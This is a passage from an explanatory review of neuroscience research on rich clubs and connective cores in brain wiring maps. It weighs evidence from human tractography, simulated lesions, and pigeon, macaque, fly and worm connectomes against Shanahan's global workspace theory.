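At the highest of these thresholds, the club had 12 members, the same six regions in each hemisphere. Three of the six were cortical: the precuneus, the superior frontal cortex and the superior parietal cortex. The others were the putamen, the thalamus and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Almost every other region of the brain had a direct link to at least one of the 12.

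The cortical members were connector hubs, as Shanahan's theory requires, but the thalamus and the putamen were provincial hubs. This classification depends partly on the threshold. Van den Heuvel and Sporns required a participation index above 0.5 for a connector hub, while Hagmann and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. A region with an index of 0.32 and enough connections would therefore be a connector hub in the earlier study and a provincial hub in the later one.

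Membership also depends on how finely researchers divide the brain. When van den Heuvel and Sporns split the cortex into 1,170 small patches, they again found a rich club, but it also included parts of the posterior and anterior cingulate cortex, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. The superior parietal cortex appeared in it about as much as chance would predict.

### Path traffic and cost

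A rich club can serve as a channel for communication only if it lies on the routes between other regions. Van den Heuvel and Sporns traced the shortest paths between all the regions outside the club. They found that 89 per cent of these paths passed through at least one club region, compared with an average of 32 per cent for randomly chosen sets of 12 regions. Nearly 66 per cent used at least one link between two club regions, compared with 4 per cent for the random sets.

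Much of this difference arises because hubs have many links, whether or not they link to one another. Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012) separated the two effects in the macaque monkey. In *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, they found that 58.4 per cent of shortest paths passed through the club, compared with 49.9 per cent in random networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links.

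In a follow-up study of the human brain, *High-cost, high-capacity backbone for global brain communication* (2012), van den Heuvel, Sporns and two colleagues found that about 69 per cent of shortest paths ran through the club, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the total cost of communication. The 69 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 89 per cent from 2011, because both figures depend on how the study divides the brain and where it sets the threshold for membership. Connections within the club tend to be long, and long fibres take up space and use energy. In Medical Xpress' *Highways of the brain* (2012), Sporns describes the higher cost as a trade-off for higher performance, including the integration of diverse signals.

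Links among the brain's hubs use a lot of wiring, so a brain organized only to save wiring would have fewer of them. Van den Heuvel and Sporns suggest that the extra links protect the network if one hub fails.

### What shortest paths assume

Researchers who count shortest paths assume that a signal always takes the route with the fewest steps or, in a weighted network, the strongest connections. To choose that route, a region would need a map of the whole network. "Brain neurons don't have maps", Sporns said in the Medical Xpress article. He suggested that signals might find short routes through the rich club, and compared this with the strategies people use to navigate social networks.

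The opposite assumption is that signals wander at random. A hub is then a poor place for a signal to arrive, because a signal at a hub with 50 links has only a 1 in 50 chance of taking the one that leads most directly to its target. A wandering signal also tends to get trapped in densely connected parts of the network, such as the rich club.

Some models fall between these extremes. *Path ensembles and a tradeoff between communication efficiency and resilience* (Avena-Koenigsberger, Mišić and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption that signals travel only by shortest paths. *Communication Efficiency and Congestion of Signal Traffic in Large-Scale Brain Networks* (Mišić, Sporns and McIntosh, 2014) simulates signal traffic over the wiring of the macaque cortex. Compared with random networks whose nodes had the same degrees, the macaque network favoured speed over the volume and reliability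 of traffic. A region on many short paths may therefore offer a fast route that is easily congested.

Broadcast in Shanahan's sense doesn't quite fit any of these pictures, because influence spreads to many regions at once. Suppose every active region affects all its neighbours after the same delay. The first effect on any distant region then arrives along a shortest path, even though nothing selects it. Later effects arrive along longer paths, some of which bypass the club. The shortest-path figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how much the club could speed up a broadcast, but they may exaggerate how much the broadcast depends on it.

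### Simulated lesions

Another way to assess the club is to delete its links from the map and measure the damage. Van den Heuvel and Sporns measured it by global efficiency, the average of 1/d over all pairs of regions, where d is the path length between them. Deleting all the links among the 12 club regions lowered efficiency by 18 per cent. Deleting links of the same total weight elsewhere lowered it by about 5 per cent at most, even when those links joined club regions to other parts of the brain. The 18 per cent drop therefore did not come simply from taking links away from hubs.

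A later study seemed to contradict this result. Andrei Irimia and John Van Horn deleted connections one at a time from the brain maps of 110 people and combined the effects on four network measures. The connections whose deletion had the largest combined effect overlapped very little with those of the rich club.

de Reus and van den Heuvel (2014), in *Simulated rich club lesioning in brain networks*, traced the disagreement largely to the choice of measures. They mapped the cortex in 219 regions, using scans of 215 people, and took the 15 per cent of regions with the most connections as the club. Deleting a single club link had little effect on the mean path length, because other paths of the same length often remained. They therefore also used communicability, a measure that counts every route between two regions but gives longer routes less weight.

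In the standard definition of communicability, a route of n steps counts for 1/n!, so a direct link counts for 1, a two-step route for 1/2 and a three-step route for 1/6. Suppose two regions have no direct link but three two-step routes between them. The path length is 2, and these routes contribute 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to communicability. If a lesion destroys one route, the path length is still 2, but the contribution falls to 1.

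The table gives the average effect of deleting one link. A feeder link joins a club region to a region outside the club, and a local link joins two regions outside it. Functional integration here measures how strongly 11 groups of regions interact, with the groups identified from activity at rest.

| Link deleted | Fall in communicability | Fall in functional integration |
|---|---|---|
| Between two club regions | 3.8% | 0.26% |
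| Feeder | 1.6% | 0.17% |
| Local | 0.4% | 0.11% |

A measure that assumed random movement reversed the order, making local links the most important and club links the least. de Reus and van den Heuvel think communicability may be closer to how the brain works, because brain networks do not appear optimised for either shortest paths or random movement. But nobody has established which measure is biologically right. Communicability also favours links between hubs by construction, since more routes pass through a link when the regions it joins have many other connections. The study did not compare the club's links with links between equally well-connected hubs in rewired networks, so its results do not show how much the club adds beyond its members' degrees.

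The 2011 and 2014 results can both be right if several routes run through the club. Losing one link then has little effect on the shortest paths because other routes remain, but losing all the links at once removes those alternatives too. Shanahan expected this kind of redundancy in real brains.

### The brain as one network

In the early maps, Hagmann and colleagues left out the structures below the cortex, while van den Heuvel and Sporns represented each thalamus as a single region. The thalamus contains several nuclei with different connections, so combining them may make it look more like a hub than any single nucleus is.

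Schulte, Senden and colleagues (2025), in *The global communication pathways of the human brain*, divided the whole brain more finely. Using scans of 32 people, they built a network of 718 regions, with 360 in the cortex, 233 in the subcortex (including 38 in the thalamus) and 125 in the cerebellum. The network had five modules, most of which crossed the traditional anatomical boundaries. One combined the whole cerebellum with parts of the brainstem and other deep structures.

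Of the 100 regions with the most connections (the hubs), 60 were subcortical and 40 cortical, although the subcortex makes up only 32 per cent of the regions in the network. All nine subcortical structures contained hubs, but each also contained regions with mainly local connections. The hubs had 93 per cent of the possible links with one another, compared with 20 per cent for the network as a whole. The 93 per cent is an unnormalised coefficient, so it is not comparable with the normalised values from other studies.

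No region of the cerebellum was among the leading hubs, though the cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. This result partly reflects how Schulte and colleagues prepared the data. Signals between the cortex and the cerebellum pass through intermediate structures, but the scans cannot distinguish these indirect routes from direct connections. The researchers therefore removed every apparent direct link between the two, which limited the number of links a cerebellar region could have.

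Schulte and colleagues then simulated how stimulation spreads through the network along all possible pathways, so their lesion test did not rely on shortest paths. Removing the 30 best-connected subcortical regions, about 4 per cent of the network, halved the influence that the cortex, subcortex and cerebellum had on one another. Removing the 30 best-connected cortical regions reduced it by 24 per cent. The researchers describe the subcortical hubs as a bottleneck where signals from across the brain converge before spreading out again, and they mention global workspace theory as one account of what such a structure might do. Their simulation supports the idea that these hubs could spread influence widely, but it did not test whether one coalition excludes others from the hubs.

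### Which regions belong to the core?

The maps agree that the brain has densely interlinked hubs, but they don't agree on which regions those are.

| Proposed core | Cortical members | Subcortical members |
|---|---|---|
| Structural core of Hagmann and colleagues | Precuneus, cuneus, posterior cingulate cortex and the adjoining isthmus, paracentral lobule, inferior and superior parietal cortex, banks of the superior temporal sulcus | Not mapped |
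| Connector hubs in Shanahan's core | Precuneus, paracentral lobule, anterior cingulate cortex and others on the midline | Not mapped |
| Rich club of van den Heuvel and Sporns | Precuneus, superior frontal cortex, superior parietal cortex | Hippocampus, putamen, thalamus |
| 100 leading hubs of Schulte and colleagues | 40 regions | 60 regions from nine structures |

The precuneus is the most consistent cortical member, appearing in all three lists that name regions. Subcortical regions also appear regularly when researchers include them in the analysis. In *Abnormal Anatomical Rich-Club Organization and Structural–Functional Coupling*, a study of Alzheimer's disease and milder memory problems, 18 of the 43 club regions were subcortical, mostly in the hippocampus and the basal ganglia.

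The prefrontal cortex's place in the connective core is less certain. Dehaene and his colleagues expected workspace neurons to be especially common in its dorsolateral part, but the structural core contains no prefrontal region. The 2011 rich club does include the superior frontal cortex. In *Disrupted rich club organization in structural brain networks*, a study of depression, the club also included the middle frontal gyrus, which contains much of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. *Group-Level Ranking-Based Hubness Analysis of Human Brain Connectome* reports hubs across almost the entire medial surface of the left hemisphere, and in the superior frontal gyri and part of the inferior frontal gyri on both sides.

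These differences do not rule out a prefrontal workspace, because Dehaene's model depends on how many neurons in an area send axons to distant parts of the cortex, while hub maps count the regions an area connects to or measure the weight of those connections. An area could have many long-range neurons but a low degree if those neurons all project to the same few regions.

Shanahan's theory is less tied to particular regions, since he defines the core by its connections and warned against overemphasizing any one structure. But the 2025 map suggests that the midline axis he described is only the cortical part of a larger core whose leading hubs are mostly below the cortex.

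## Errors and alternative explanations in the wiring evidence

The human maps that show a core all come from diffusion scans, and nobody can check such a map against the wiring of the living brain that was scanned. Errors in the software could therefore create false hubs or hide real ones. Even a perfect map would not show why the hubs are so densely interlinked, because such a rich club can arise for reasons unrelated to communication.

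### False and missing pathways

To measure the errors, researchers need a scan of a brain whose wiring they know. Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) simulated one in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*. A radiologist picked out 25 large fibre bundles from a high-quality scan of one person. The team then computed the scan that a brain with only these bundles would produce, added the noise and distortions of a real scanner, and held an open competition to reconstruct the bundles. Twenty research groups submitted 96 attempts.

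The average attempt recovered 21 of the 25 bundles, though only about a third of their volume. It also produced 88 bundles that did not exist. Better scans would not solve the problem, because tractography software still produced about 102 false bundles when the organisers gave it the exact fibre directions.

Many of these errors arise where bundles run through the same narrow passage. Suppose one bundle joins A to B, another joins C to D, and the two run side by side for part of their length. The fibres there all point the same way, so the software can enter the passage along one bundle and leave along the other. The four end regions form six pairs, so four false connections are possible alongside the two real ones. Six of the simulated bundles converge like this in the temporal lobe. If their 12 ends are all separate, they form 66 pairs, and 60 of those would be false connections.

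Forty-one of the false bundles appeared in most of the attempts, although the groups used different methods. Keeping only the connections that most participants share, as van den Heuvel and Sporns did, removes random errors but not those that the layout of the white matter causes in everyone. Some false bundles resembled known brain pathways, so a plausible shape is poor evidence that a bundle exists.

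Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against expecting the same ratio of false to true bundles in real studies. Their simulated brain was simpler than a real one, and they had built it using tractography. They also did not measure how the errors affect hubs. A false bundle adds a link to the region at each end, so regions whose fibres pass through crowded white matter could look better connected than they are. The match that Hagmann and colleagues found between wiring and resting activity cannot confirm individual links. Tractography's basic limitation also remains, as *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* (2026) still describes the traced lines as algorithmic reconstructions, not axons.

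### How processing choices move the hubs

In *Can hubs of the human connectome be identified consistently with diffusion MRI?*, Gajwani, Oldham and colleagues (2023) processed scans of 294 healthy young adults in 1,760 ways, varying the tractography method, the atlas that divides the cortex into regions, and the rules for combining people's data into one map.

The largest differences came from the choice between deterministic tractography, which follows the single best estimate of direction at each point, and probabilistic tractography, which samples from a range of likely directions. With an atlas of 200 regions, the deterministic method put the strongest hubs around the paracentral lobule and the supplementary motor area, while the probabilistic method put them in the primary visual cortex. The average correlation between the two methods' rankings of regions was only 0.30. Across 30 maps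 with the same density of links, the region that ranked fourth on average ranged from first to 43rd.

Larger regions also tend to have greater total connection weight, because they have room for more fibres. The median correlation between a region's surface area and the total weight of its connections was 0.82. In an atlas with 68 cortical regions, the strongest hub was the superior frontal region, one of the largest. When finer atlases divided this region, its inner surface had relatively weak connections. The 2011 rich-club study also used 68 cortical regions, and the superior frontal cortex was one of the three cortical members of the rich club.

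The size of brain regions does not fully explain the wiring evidence. The median correlation with area falls to 0.44 when researchers count links, as in the basic rich-club test, instead of adding up their weights. After Gajwani and colleagues statistically removed the effect of area from the weights, the corrected values still had an average correlation of 0.63 with the originals. Hagmann and colleagues also divided their connection weights by cortical surface, which should remove much of the bias.

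The threshold for keeping a link affects a region's number of links, or degree, more than their total weight. Suppose a region has five links of weight 1 and five of weight 0.02. Dropping the weak ones halves its degree, from 10 to 5, but lowers its total weight by only 2 per cent, from 5.1 to 5. Gajwani and colleagues found this pattern in their maps. A core defined by degree is therefore more sensitive to an arbitrary cut-off than one defined by total weight.

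These results make it unsafe to name the members of the core from a single map. They are less informative about whether a core exists, because Gajwani and colleagues measured the number and strength of each region's connections but not whether those connections led to other modules.

### A cortex with most of its possible links

Tract tracing avoids the errors of tractography, but its estimates of how many links exist differ widely. In *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013) divided the macaque cortex into 91 areas and injected 29 of them with a tracer that travels backwards along axons, labelling the cells elsewhere that send fibres to the injected area. They found 66 per cent of the 812 possible one-way links among the 29 injected areas (29 × 28). Earlier maps, pieced together from many laboratories' publications, contained between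 5 and 37 per cent of possible links, partly because some of them counted untested links as absent.

A network this dense can't be a small world in Watts and Strogatz's sense. If 66 per cent of pairs have a direct link and the rest are two steps apart, the mean path length is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.34. Almost any arrangement of the same number of links would give that figure, so rewiring some of them as shortcuts would barely change it. The network also can't be much more clustered than a random one. A random network's clustering coefficient roughly equals its density, here 0.66, and the coefficient can't exceed 1, so the ratio between the two networks is at most about 1.5. For the ring of 100 nodes, the ratio was about 12.

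The extra links do not seem to be trivial. When Markov and colleagues left out every link with fewer than ten labelled cells per injection on average, the density only fell to 53 per cent. That is still above the density of about 42 per cent beyond which shortcuts made little difference to path length in their simulations of rewired rings.

The better reply depends on how much the links differ in strength. The strongest were about 100,000 times as strong as the weakest, and strength fell steeply with distance. More than 70 per cent of the cells that project to any one spot lie within about 2.5 millimetres of it. Nearly all pairs of areas less than 10 millimetres apart had a link, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those at least 40 millimetres apart. The cortex still saves wiring, because most of its fibres are short and many of its long links are very thin. A map that counts every link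 equally does not show this. But ignoring the thin links makes sense only if they do little, and Markov and colleagues think they could have various roles.

Shanahan argued that direct links between all processes would require too much wiring. The macaque cortex has direct links between most pairs of areas, which weakens this premise. His conclusion could still hold at a finer scale, because an area contains many processes and a thin link between two areas may reach only a few of them. The others would still need shared routes.

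The dense map does contain a core, made up of 17 of the 29 areas. These areas had 92 per cent of the possible links with one another, compared with 49 per cent among the other 12 areas and 54 per cent between the two groups. Unlike the structural core of Hagmann and colleagues, this core includes prefrontal areas. But it includes more than half of the areas studied, so it is hardly the small set of hubs that Shanahan described, and less obviously a bottleneck.

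### Large modules and misleading hubs

Researchers also look for hubs in functional connectivity, where a region's degree is the number of regions whose activity correlates with its own. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, objected that degree may mostly reflect the size of the region's module. If activity in all the regions of a module is correlated, a region in a large module has a high degree even if it doesn't link other regions together.

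Suppose one module has 40 regions and another has 10, and that all the regions within each module are correlated with each other. Every region in the large module has a degree of at least 39. A region in the small module that also correlates with three regions in each of five other modules has a degree of 9 + 15 = 24. By degree, this connector ranks below every region in the large module, even though it links modules. The participation index reverses the order, giving 0 for a region in the large module with no outside links and 0.78 for the connector.

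Power and colleagues therefore looked for regions that take part in several subnetworks, and for places where several brain systems lie close together. The two methods agreed on a set of regions that differed from earlier lists of hubs. *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size on Degree* (Liu and Tian, 2014) addressed a related problem in maps whose nodes are voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. A large brain region contains many voxels with similar activity, which raises the degree of each. After correcting for this, Liu and Tian concluded that the usual measure had overestimated the degree of previously identified hubs.

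The confusion may be one reason why functional studies disagree about hubs. *Meta-connectomic analysis maps consistent, reproducible, and transcriptionally relevant functional connectome hubs* (2022) reports that some studies place the default mode network's hubs on the side of the parietal lobe and others on the midline, and that studies also disagree about sensory and motor regions.

This doesn't directly undermine a core found in the wiring, and it supports Shanahan's insistence on connector hubs. A map of functional degree, however, is weak evidence for a core, even if it picks out the precuneus. Evidence from outside the scanner is more useful. Power's thesis, *Defining and Describing the Functional Network Organization of the Healthy Human Brain*, describes a collaboration that tested predictions about critical nodes against a large neuropsychological database and confirmed them.

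### Rich clubs as by-products

The rewired networks in the standard rich-club test keep every node's degree but don't account for the resources that long fibres require, so they contain far more long connections than any brain could support. Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, made fairer comparisons using the map of 998 patches from Hagmann and colleagues. One set of rewired networks also preserved the total length of each patch's connections. In another, the connections were about 30 per cent shorter on average.

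The table gives the weighted density of links among the 100 patches with the most connections, and the strength of the "s-core". Samu and colleagues found the s-core by pruning the network as Hagmann and colleagues did, but based on connection weights. A higher s-core strength means that the core held together through more of the pruning.

| Network | Rich-club density | Strength of s-core |
|---|---|---|
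| Human cortex | 0.164 | 13.1 |
| Rewired, same degrees | 0.106 | 12.1 |
| Rewired, same degrees and wiring length | 0.163 | 11.4 |
| Rewired, same degrees and shorter wiring | 0.164 | 13.0 |

The normalised rich-club coefficient is 0.164 / 0.106 = 1.55 against the usual random networks, which indicates a clear rich club. It is 1.01 against networks with the same wiring length, so the excess almost disappears. The s-core, which lies towards the back of the midline around the precuneus and the cingulate cortex, is stronger than expected from degree and wiring length. But it links directly to only 33 per cent of the other patches, compared with 89 per cent for the 100 rich-club patches. The part of the core that wiring length cannot explain is therefore less well placed for direct broadcast.

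*Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* (Rubinov, 2016) offers a different explanation, based on maps of mouse and fruit fly brains. Rubinov generated networks that matched the real brain in a few chosen respects and were otherwise as random as possible. Networks that matched wiring cost did not reproduce the rich clubs, even when they also matched each area's total connection weight. The rich clubs did appear when the networks matched both that total weight and the weight inside each module. In those networks, the mouse's two rich clubs had 95 and 104 per cent of their real density, and the fly's two had 97 and 101 per cent.

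Hubs connect strongly to each other because ordinary areas use most of their connection weight inside their own modules and have little left for a hub. A hub's many strong connections therefore go mostly to other hubs, which have weight to spare. Rubinov compares the result to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces that a builder creates as a by-product of setting an arch in a rectangular frame. On this view, researchers who report modules, hubs and a rich club as three separate discoveries are counting the same facts more than once.

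The two studies disagree about wiring cost. One possible reason is that, in Samu and colleagues' study, the networks with the same wiring length as the real cortex still shared about half of its links, which would help to preserve its rich club. Another is that one study used a sparse human map from tractography, while the other used dense animal maps. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* (2013) reports an intermediate result, attributing much but not all of the network organisation in the macaque cortex and the nervous system of a small worm to wiring cost and short paths.

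Shanahan can accept much of this, since he suggested that brains may first have evolved a connective core to save space and energy. A structure can acquire a use after it appears, and Rubinov proposes that the default mode network arose as a by-product that human cognition later used. Signals can travel along links between hubs whatever the origin of those links. But Rubinov's results count against wiring cost as the whole explanation. They also weaken the inference that unusually dense links among hubs evolved for broadcast, since a brain may have such links without that selection.

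More recent work has not settled the matter. The 2025 map by Schulte and colleagues cannot resolve it because its rich-club coefficient is unnormalised. *Modeling the influences of non-local connectomic projections on geometrically constrained cortical dynamics* (2026) uses a more suitable design. Its simulations separately vary how quickly connections become rarer with distance, how strongly they favour hubs, and how strongly they favour links between hubs, so a rich club's effect on spontaneous activity can be separated from the effects of distance and of hubs alone.

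### Differences between healthy people

Most of these human maps combine several people, which can hide differences between them. Kocher, Gleichgerrcht and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in the anatomical distribution of nodes participating in rich club*, mapped 43 healthy adults individually, dividing each brain into 82 regions. On average, a person's rich club contained 45 of these regions, with a standard deviation of 13. The most frequent member, the right lateral occipital cortex, appeared in 91 per cent of people. The table shows how often the members of the 2011 club appeared.

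| Region in the 2011 rich club | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 81% | 81% |
| Precuneus | 81% | 74% |
| Superior frontal cortex | 60% | 65% |
| Superior parietal cortex | 56% | 67% |
| Thalamus | 63% | 60% |
| Putamen | 2% | 7% |

The clubs are so large that the percentages look more impressive than they are, although Kocher and colleagues emphasise the consistency of these results. If 45 of the 82 regions were chosen at random for each person's club, each region would appear in about 55 per cent of people. The hippocampus and the precuneus are clearly above that level. The superior frontal cortex, the superior parietal cortex and the thalamus are close to it, and the putamen is almost always absent.

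Part of the disagreement with the 2011 study comes from how the two studies defined the rich club. Kocher and colleagues included regions at any degree for which the normalised coefficient exceeded 1, whereas the 2011 study's 12 regions were those that remained at a high threshold. A club with more than half of the brain's regions is too large to be the core Shanahan had in mind.

Some of the variation between people may also be noise, and Gajwani and colleagues describe separating noise from real differences as an unsolved problem. Repeated scans of the same person can help. Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015), in *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, studied one person in detail and found features of functional organisation that differed from the group average. Such differences are compatible with Shanahan's theory, which is not tied to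 particular regions. But a researcher testing whether reportable events coincide with activity in the core may need to map each participant's core first, since a list of regions from a group average could miss part of it.

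## Wiring maps of birds, monkeys, flies and worms

Shanahan had already seen a map of human brain wiring when he described the connective core, so a map of a bird's brain tests his idea better than another human map would. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago, and bird and mammal forebrains look very different. Yet some birds solve problems as well as apes do. If that ability depends on a connective core, birds should have one too.

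### From scattered tracer studies to one map

Shanahan recalls he could not check this prediction at first, because nobody had a wiring map of a bird's brain. Then he met the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, who told him the data already existed in many separate tracer studies and only had to be combined.

Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, combined more than forty years of this work on the pigeon. They divided the telencephalon, the largest part of the forebrain, into 52 regions and made a table with a row and a column for each. A cell contained a 1 if a study had demonstrated a pathway from one region to the other, and a 0 otherwise. The table has 344 one-way links, or 13 per cent of the 52 × 51 = 2,652 possible.

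A 0 can therefore mean that a pathway is absent or that nobody has found it. Each region had been the target of at least one tracer study, so researchers had some chance of finding each link. But the table may list more links for some regions only because researchers studied them more thoroughly. It also doesn't give the strength of links, so it can't show whether those between hubs are strong.

The pigeon network is a small world by the usual index, which divides a network's clustering by its path length, each measured relative to random networks. A value clearly above 1 indicates a small world. Compared with random networks that kept each region's number of links, the pigeon network scored 1.40, between cat cortex (1.30) and macaque cortex (1.71). The published value against simple random networks is only 1.04, but this appears to be a mistake. A simple random network's clustering coefficient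 roughly equals its density, which is 0.13 here, but the paper gives 0.26, as if the random networks had twice as many links. With 0.13, the index would be about 2.

Dividing the network into modules took more judgement. The algorithm always split it into two large modules. Shanahan and colleagues then adjusted this division by hand to get five, which scored slightly better on the standard measure of modularity and made more anatomical sense. They named them associative, cortico-hippocampal, visual, viscero-limbic and auditory. The choice of modules affects which regions qualify as connector hubs.

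### The pigeon's five hubs

Five regions lay on more shortest paths than any others, and they were also the only five in the top ten for both incoming and outgoing links. All five had connections spread across several modules. Shanahan and colleagues proposed that these connector hubs form the pigeon's connective core.

| Hub | Likely counterpart or role | Other hubs it links to | In the rich club? |
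|---|---|---|---|
| Nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) | Works like the prefrontal cortex | Both arcopallial hubs | Yes |
| Arcopallium dorsale | Premotor | NCL, arcopallium intermedium | Yes |
| Arcopallium intermedium | Premotor | NCL, arcopallium dorsale, parahippocampal area | Yes |
| Parahippocampal area | Part of the hippocampal formation | Arcopallium intermedium, dorsolateral corticoid area | No |
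| Dorsolateral corticoid area | Connections resemble those of the cingulate cortex | Parahippocampal area | No |

All the links between hubs in this table run in both directions, and together they make up 10 of the 20 possible one-way links. The hubs are much more densely linked than the network as a whole, but only three of the five are all linked to one another, and the other two form a chain attached to that group. A second measure, which Shanahan had helped devise, identifies a set of regions that are both central and densely interlinked. That set included the same three hubs and a region called the mesopallium dorsale, but again not the hippocampal hub.

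The prediction was partly successful. The theory led Shanahan to look for a core before anyone had assembled the data, and the prefrontal-like NCL could have turned out to be peripheral. However, when he wrote in 2012 that he expected the core to include the NCL and the hippocampal formation, he also cited the pigeon study as already submitted, so the passage doesn't show that he named these regions before seeing the results. Any ranking will have some regions at the top, so finding five leading regions is weak evidence for the theory. Better evidence is that the NCL was among them and belonged to the rich club. The hippocampal formation fits less well, since it contains a hub but is only loosely connected to the others.

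The map also comes from a pigeon, not one of the crows whose toolmaking motivated the theory. Shanahan expected the larger forebrains of the crow family to have the same layout, but *Connectomes*, a 2023 review, still describes the pigeon's map as the only one available for a bird. Recordings from crows do link one of the hubs, the NCL, to perception. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) describe how some NCL neurons became active when a crow reported seeing a faint stimulus, whether or not the stimulus was there. They regard the pigeon's core as a potential workspace, but accept that rival theories of consciousness could also explain the recordings.

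### Cats and macaques

Tracer studies had already revealed hubs in two mammals. In 2010 Gorka Zamora-López and colleagues described a group of cortical hubs in the cat that includes two areas of the insula, the posterior cingulate cortex and area 35, which lies next to the hippocampus. For the macaque, Harriger and colleagues used a database of 410 tracer studies to build a network of 242 cortical regions with 4,090 one-way links. The network had five modules, and 58 per cent of the links connected regions in the same module. Its rich club included parts of the prefrontal, parietal, temporal and insular cortex and had members across the modules.

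Tracers show the direction of links, which human scans cannot, so the macaque map also shows that some club regions mainly receive paths from the rest of the cortex while others mainly send them out. This is what one might expect if influence converges on a core and then spreads out again. But like the pigeon map, the macaque map treats untested links as absent, and it contains only 7 per cent of the possible links, far fewer than Markov and colleagues found.

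Shanahan and colleagues think birds and mammals probably inherited the hippocampal formation from a common ancestor. The NCL and the arcopallial hubs probably evolved independently of their mammalian counterparts, so only these hubs could support the idea that similar demands on intelligence produced similar networks.

### Networks of neurons and networks of regions

In all the maps described so far, a node is a region that may contain millions of neurons. In the maps of worms and flies, a node can be a single neuron and a link one or more synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A hub in these maps can therefore be a single neuron rather than a whole region.

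Suppose a region has 1,000 neurons, and a different 100 of them project to each of ten other regions. The region looks like a hub because it has ten outgoing links, but activity that reaches only one of its neurons will affect only one other region unless neurons within the hub pass it on. A single neuron with ten targets sends its impulses to all ten. A hub region's outgoing links therefore allow it to spread activity widely, but the connections among its own neurons determine whether it does.

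### The worm's eleven neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. Kim and Min describe a 2013 study in which Emma Towlson and colleagues analysed 279 of them, joined by 2,287 synaptic connections. Eleven neurons formed a rich club. Ten of these are command interneurons, which control forward and backward movement, and the other senses body stretch and adjusts movement in response. The eleven make up 4 per cent of the neurons but take part in 52 per cent of the connections between modules.

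Ten of the worm's rich-club neurons also form a bottleneck. *The hourglass organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* traces paths from sensory neurons to motor neurons and finds that these ten are enough to cover 90 per cent of those paths. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* reports that the club's members seem to be important in driving global brain states. The worm therefore has much of what Shanahan looks for in a core: a few interlinked hubs that connect modules, lie between the senses and the muscles, and influence the whole system.

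But the club's membership depends on what counts as a link. Worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that can act without a synapse. In the network of neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules, the rich club has 156 members, more than half of the worm's neurons. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* maps signalling by dopamine, serotonin and related substances. The rich club in that network consists of sensory and motor neurons, whereas all members of the synaptic club are interneurons.

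### The fly's forty thousand

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has been mapped at both scales. In *Connectomics-Based Analysis of Information Flow in the Drosophila Brain*, Shih, Sporns and colleagues (2015) estimated the links between 49 regions from images of 12,995 neurons. The innermost part of the rich club had nine regions, four on each side of the brain and the fan-shaped body in the middle, which is part of a centre for steering and decision making.

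Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, analysed the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. The diagram contains 127,978 neurons and about 2.6 million connections, counting only those with at least five synapses. The rich club consists of the 40,218 neurons with more than 37 connections each, almost a third of the total. However, the best-connected neurons, those with more than 92 connections, do not connect preferentially to one another, and Lin and colleagues found no equivalent of the worm's command neurons.

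| Network | Nodes | Members of the rich club | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 52 regions | 3 | 6% |
| Fly, by region | 49 regions | 9 | 18% |
| Fly, by neuron | 127,978 neurons | 40,218 | 31% |
| Worm, synapses | 279 neurons | 11 | 4% |
| Worm, neuropeptides | 302 neurons | 156 | 52% |

The shares are not strictly comparable because the studies used different criteria for membership in the club. Lin and colleagues also warn against direct comparisons between networks of such different sizes. But two of their other results make a small core of neurons unlikely. When they removed neurons starting with the best connected, most of the brain remained a single network until they reached neurons with about 50 connections, when it split into its left and right halves. They also compared the brain with random networks that had the same number of connections within and between its 78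 anatomical regions. The brain's rich club was no denser than those in the random networks, so the number of connections within and between regions can account for it.

In the preprint of their paper, Lin and colleagues define a broadcaster as a rich-club neuron with at least five times as many outgoing as incoming connections. They found 676, but many of these belong to early stages of vision, including the circuit that detects motion. Shanahan uses "broadcast" to mean sending a signal to the whole brain, whereas these neurons send signals to many others but not necessarily that widely.

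### What a worm's rich club implies

Crows can combine skills in new ways, and nobody claims that worms can. If the worm has a connective core, then either a core does not indicate sophisticated cognition, or such cognition requires something besides the right network.

Shanahan called a connective core necessary but not sufficient for sophisticated cognition, so the worm does not contradict his theory. The worm's hubs mostly link its senses to a few movements, which gives a core little to combine, while a crow has many learned skills. The number of hubs is therefore a poor guide to intelligence, because it leaves out what the hubs connect.

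The reply makes the pigeon result less informative, because if simple and clever animals both have cores, finding one in a pigeon does little to explain why some birds are clever. The result still matters, because a clever animal without a core would refute the claim that a core is necessary for intelligence, and the pigeon could have been such an animal. To show that a core contributes to intelligence, however, researchers would need to find a feature of it that varies with animals' abilities, or interfere with the core and see which abilities suffer.

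It would be hard to establish that an animal has no connective core, because the answer can depend on the scale of the wiring map. The fly brain, for example, has a compact rich club among its regions but not among its neurons. Shanahan defined the core for networks in general and did not say which scale to use. His processes are populations of neurons, which favours regions or a slightly finer scale, but the theory needs a firmer rule before a missing core can count as evidence against it.

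### Could an insect be conscious?

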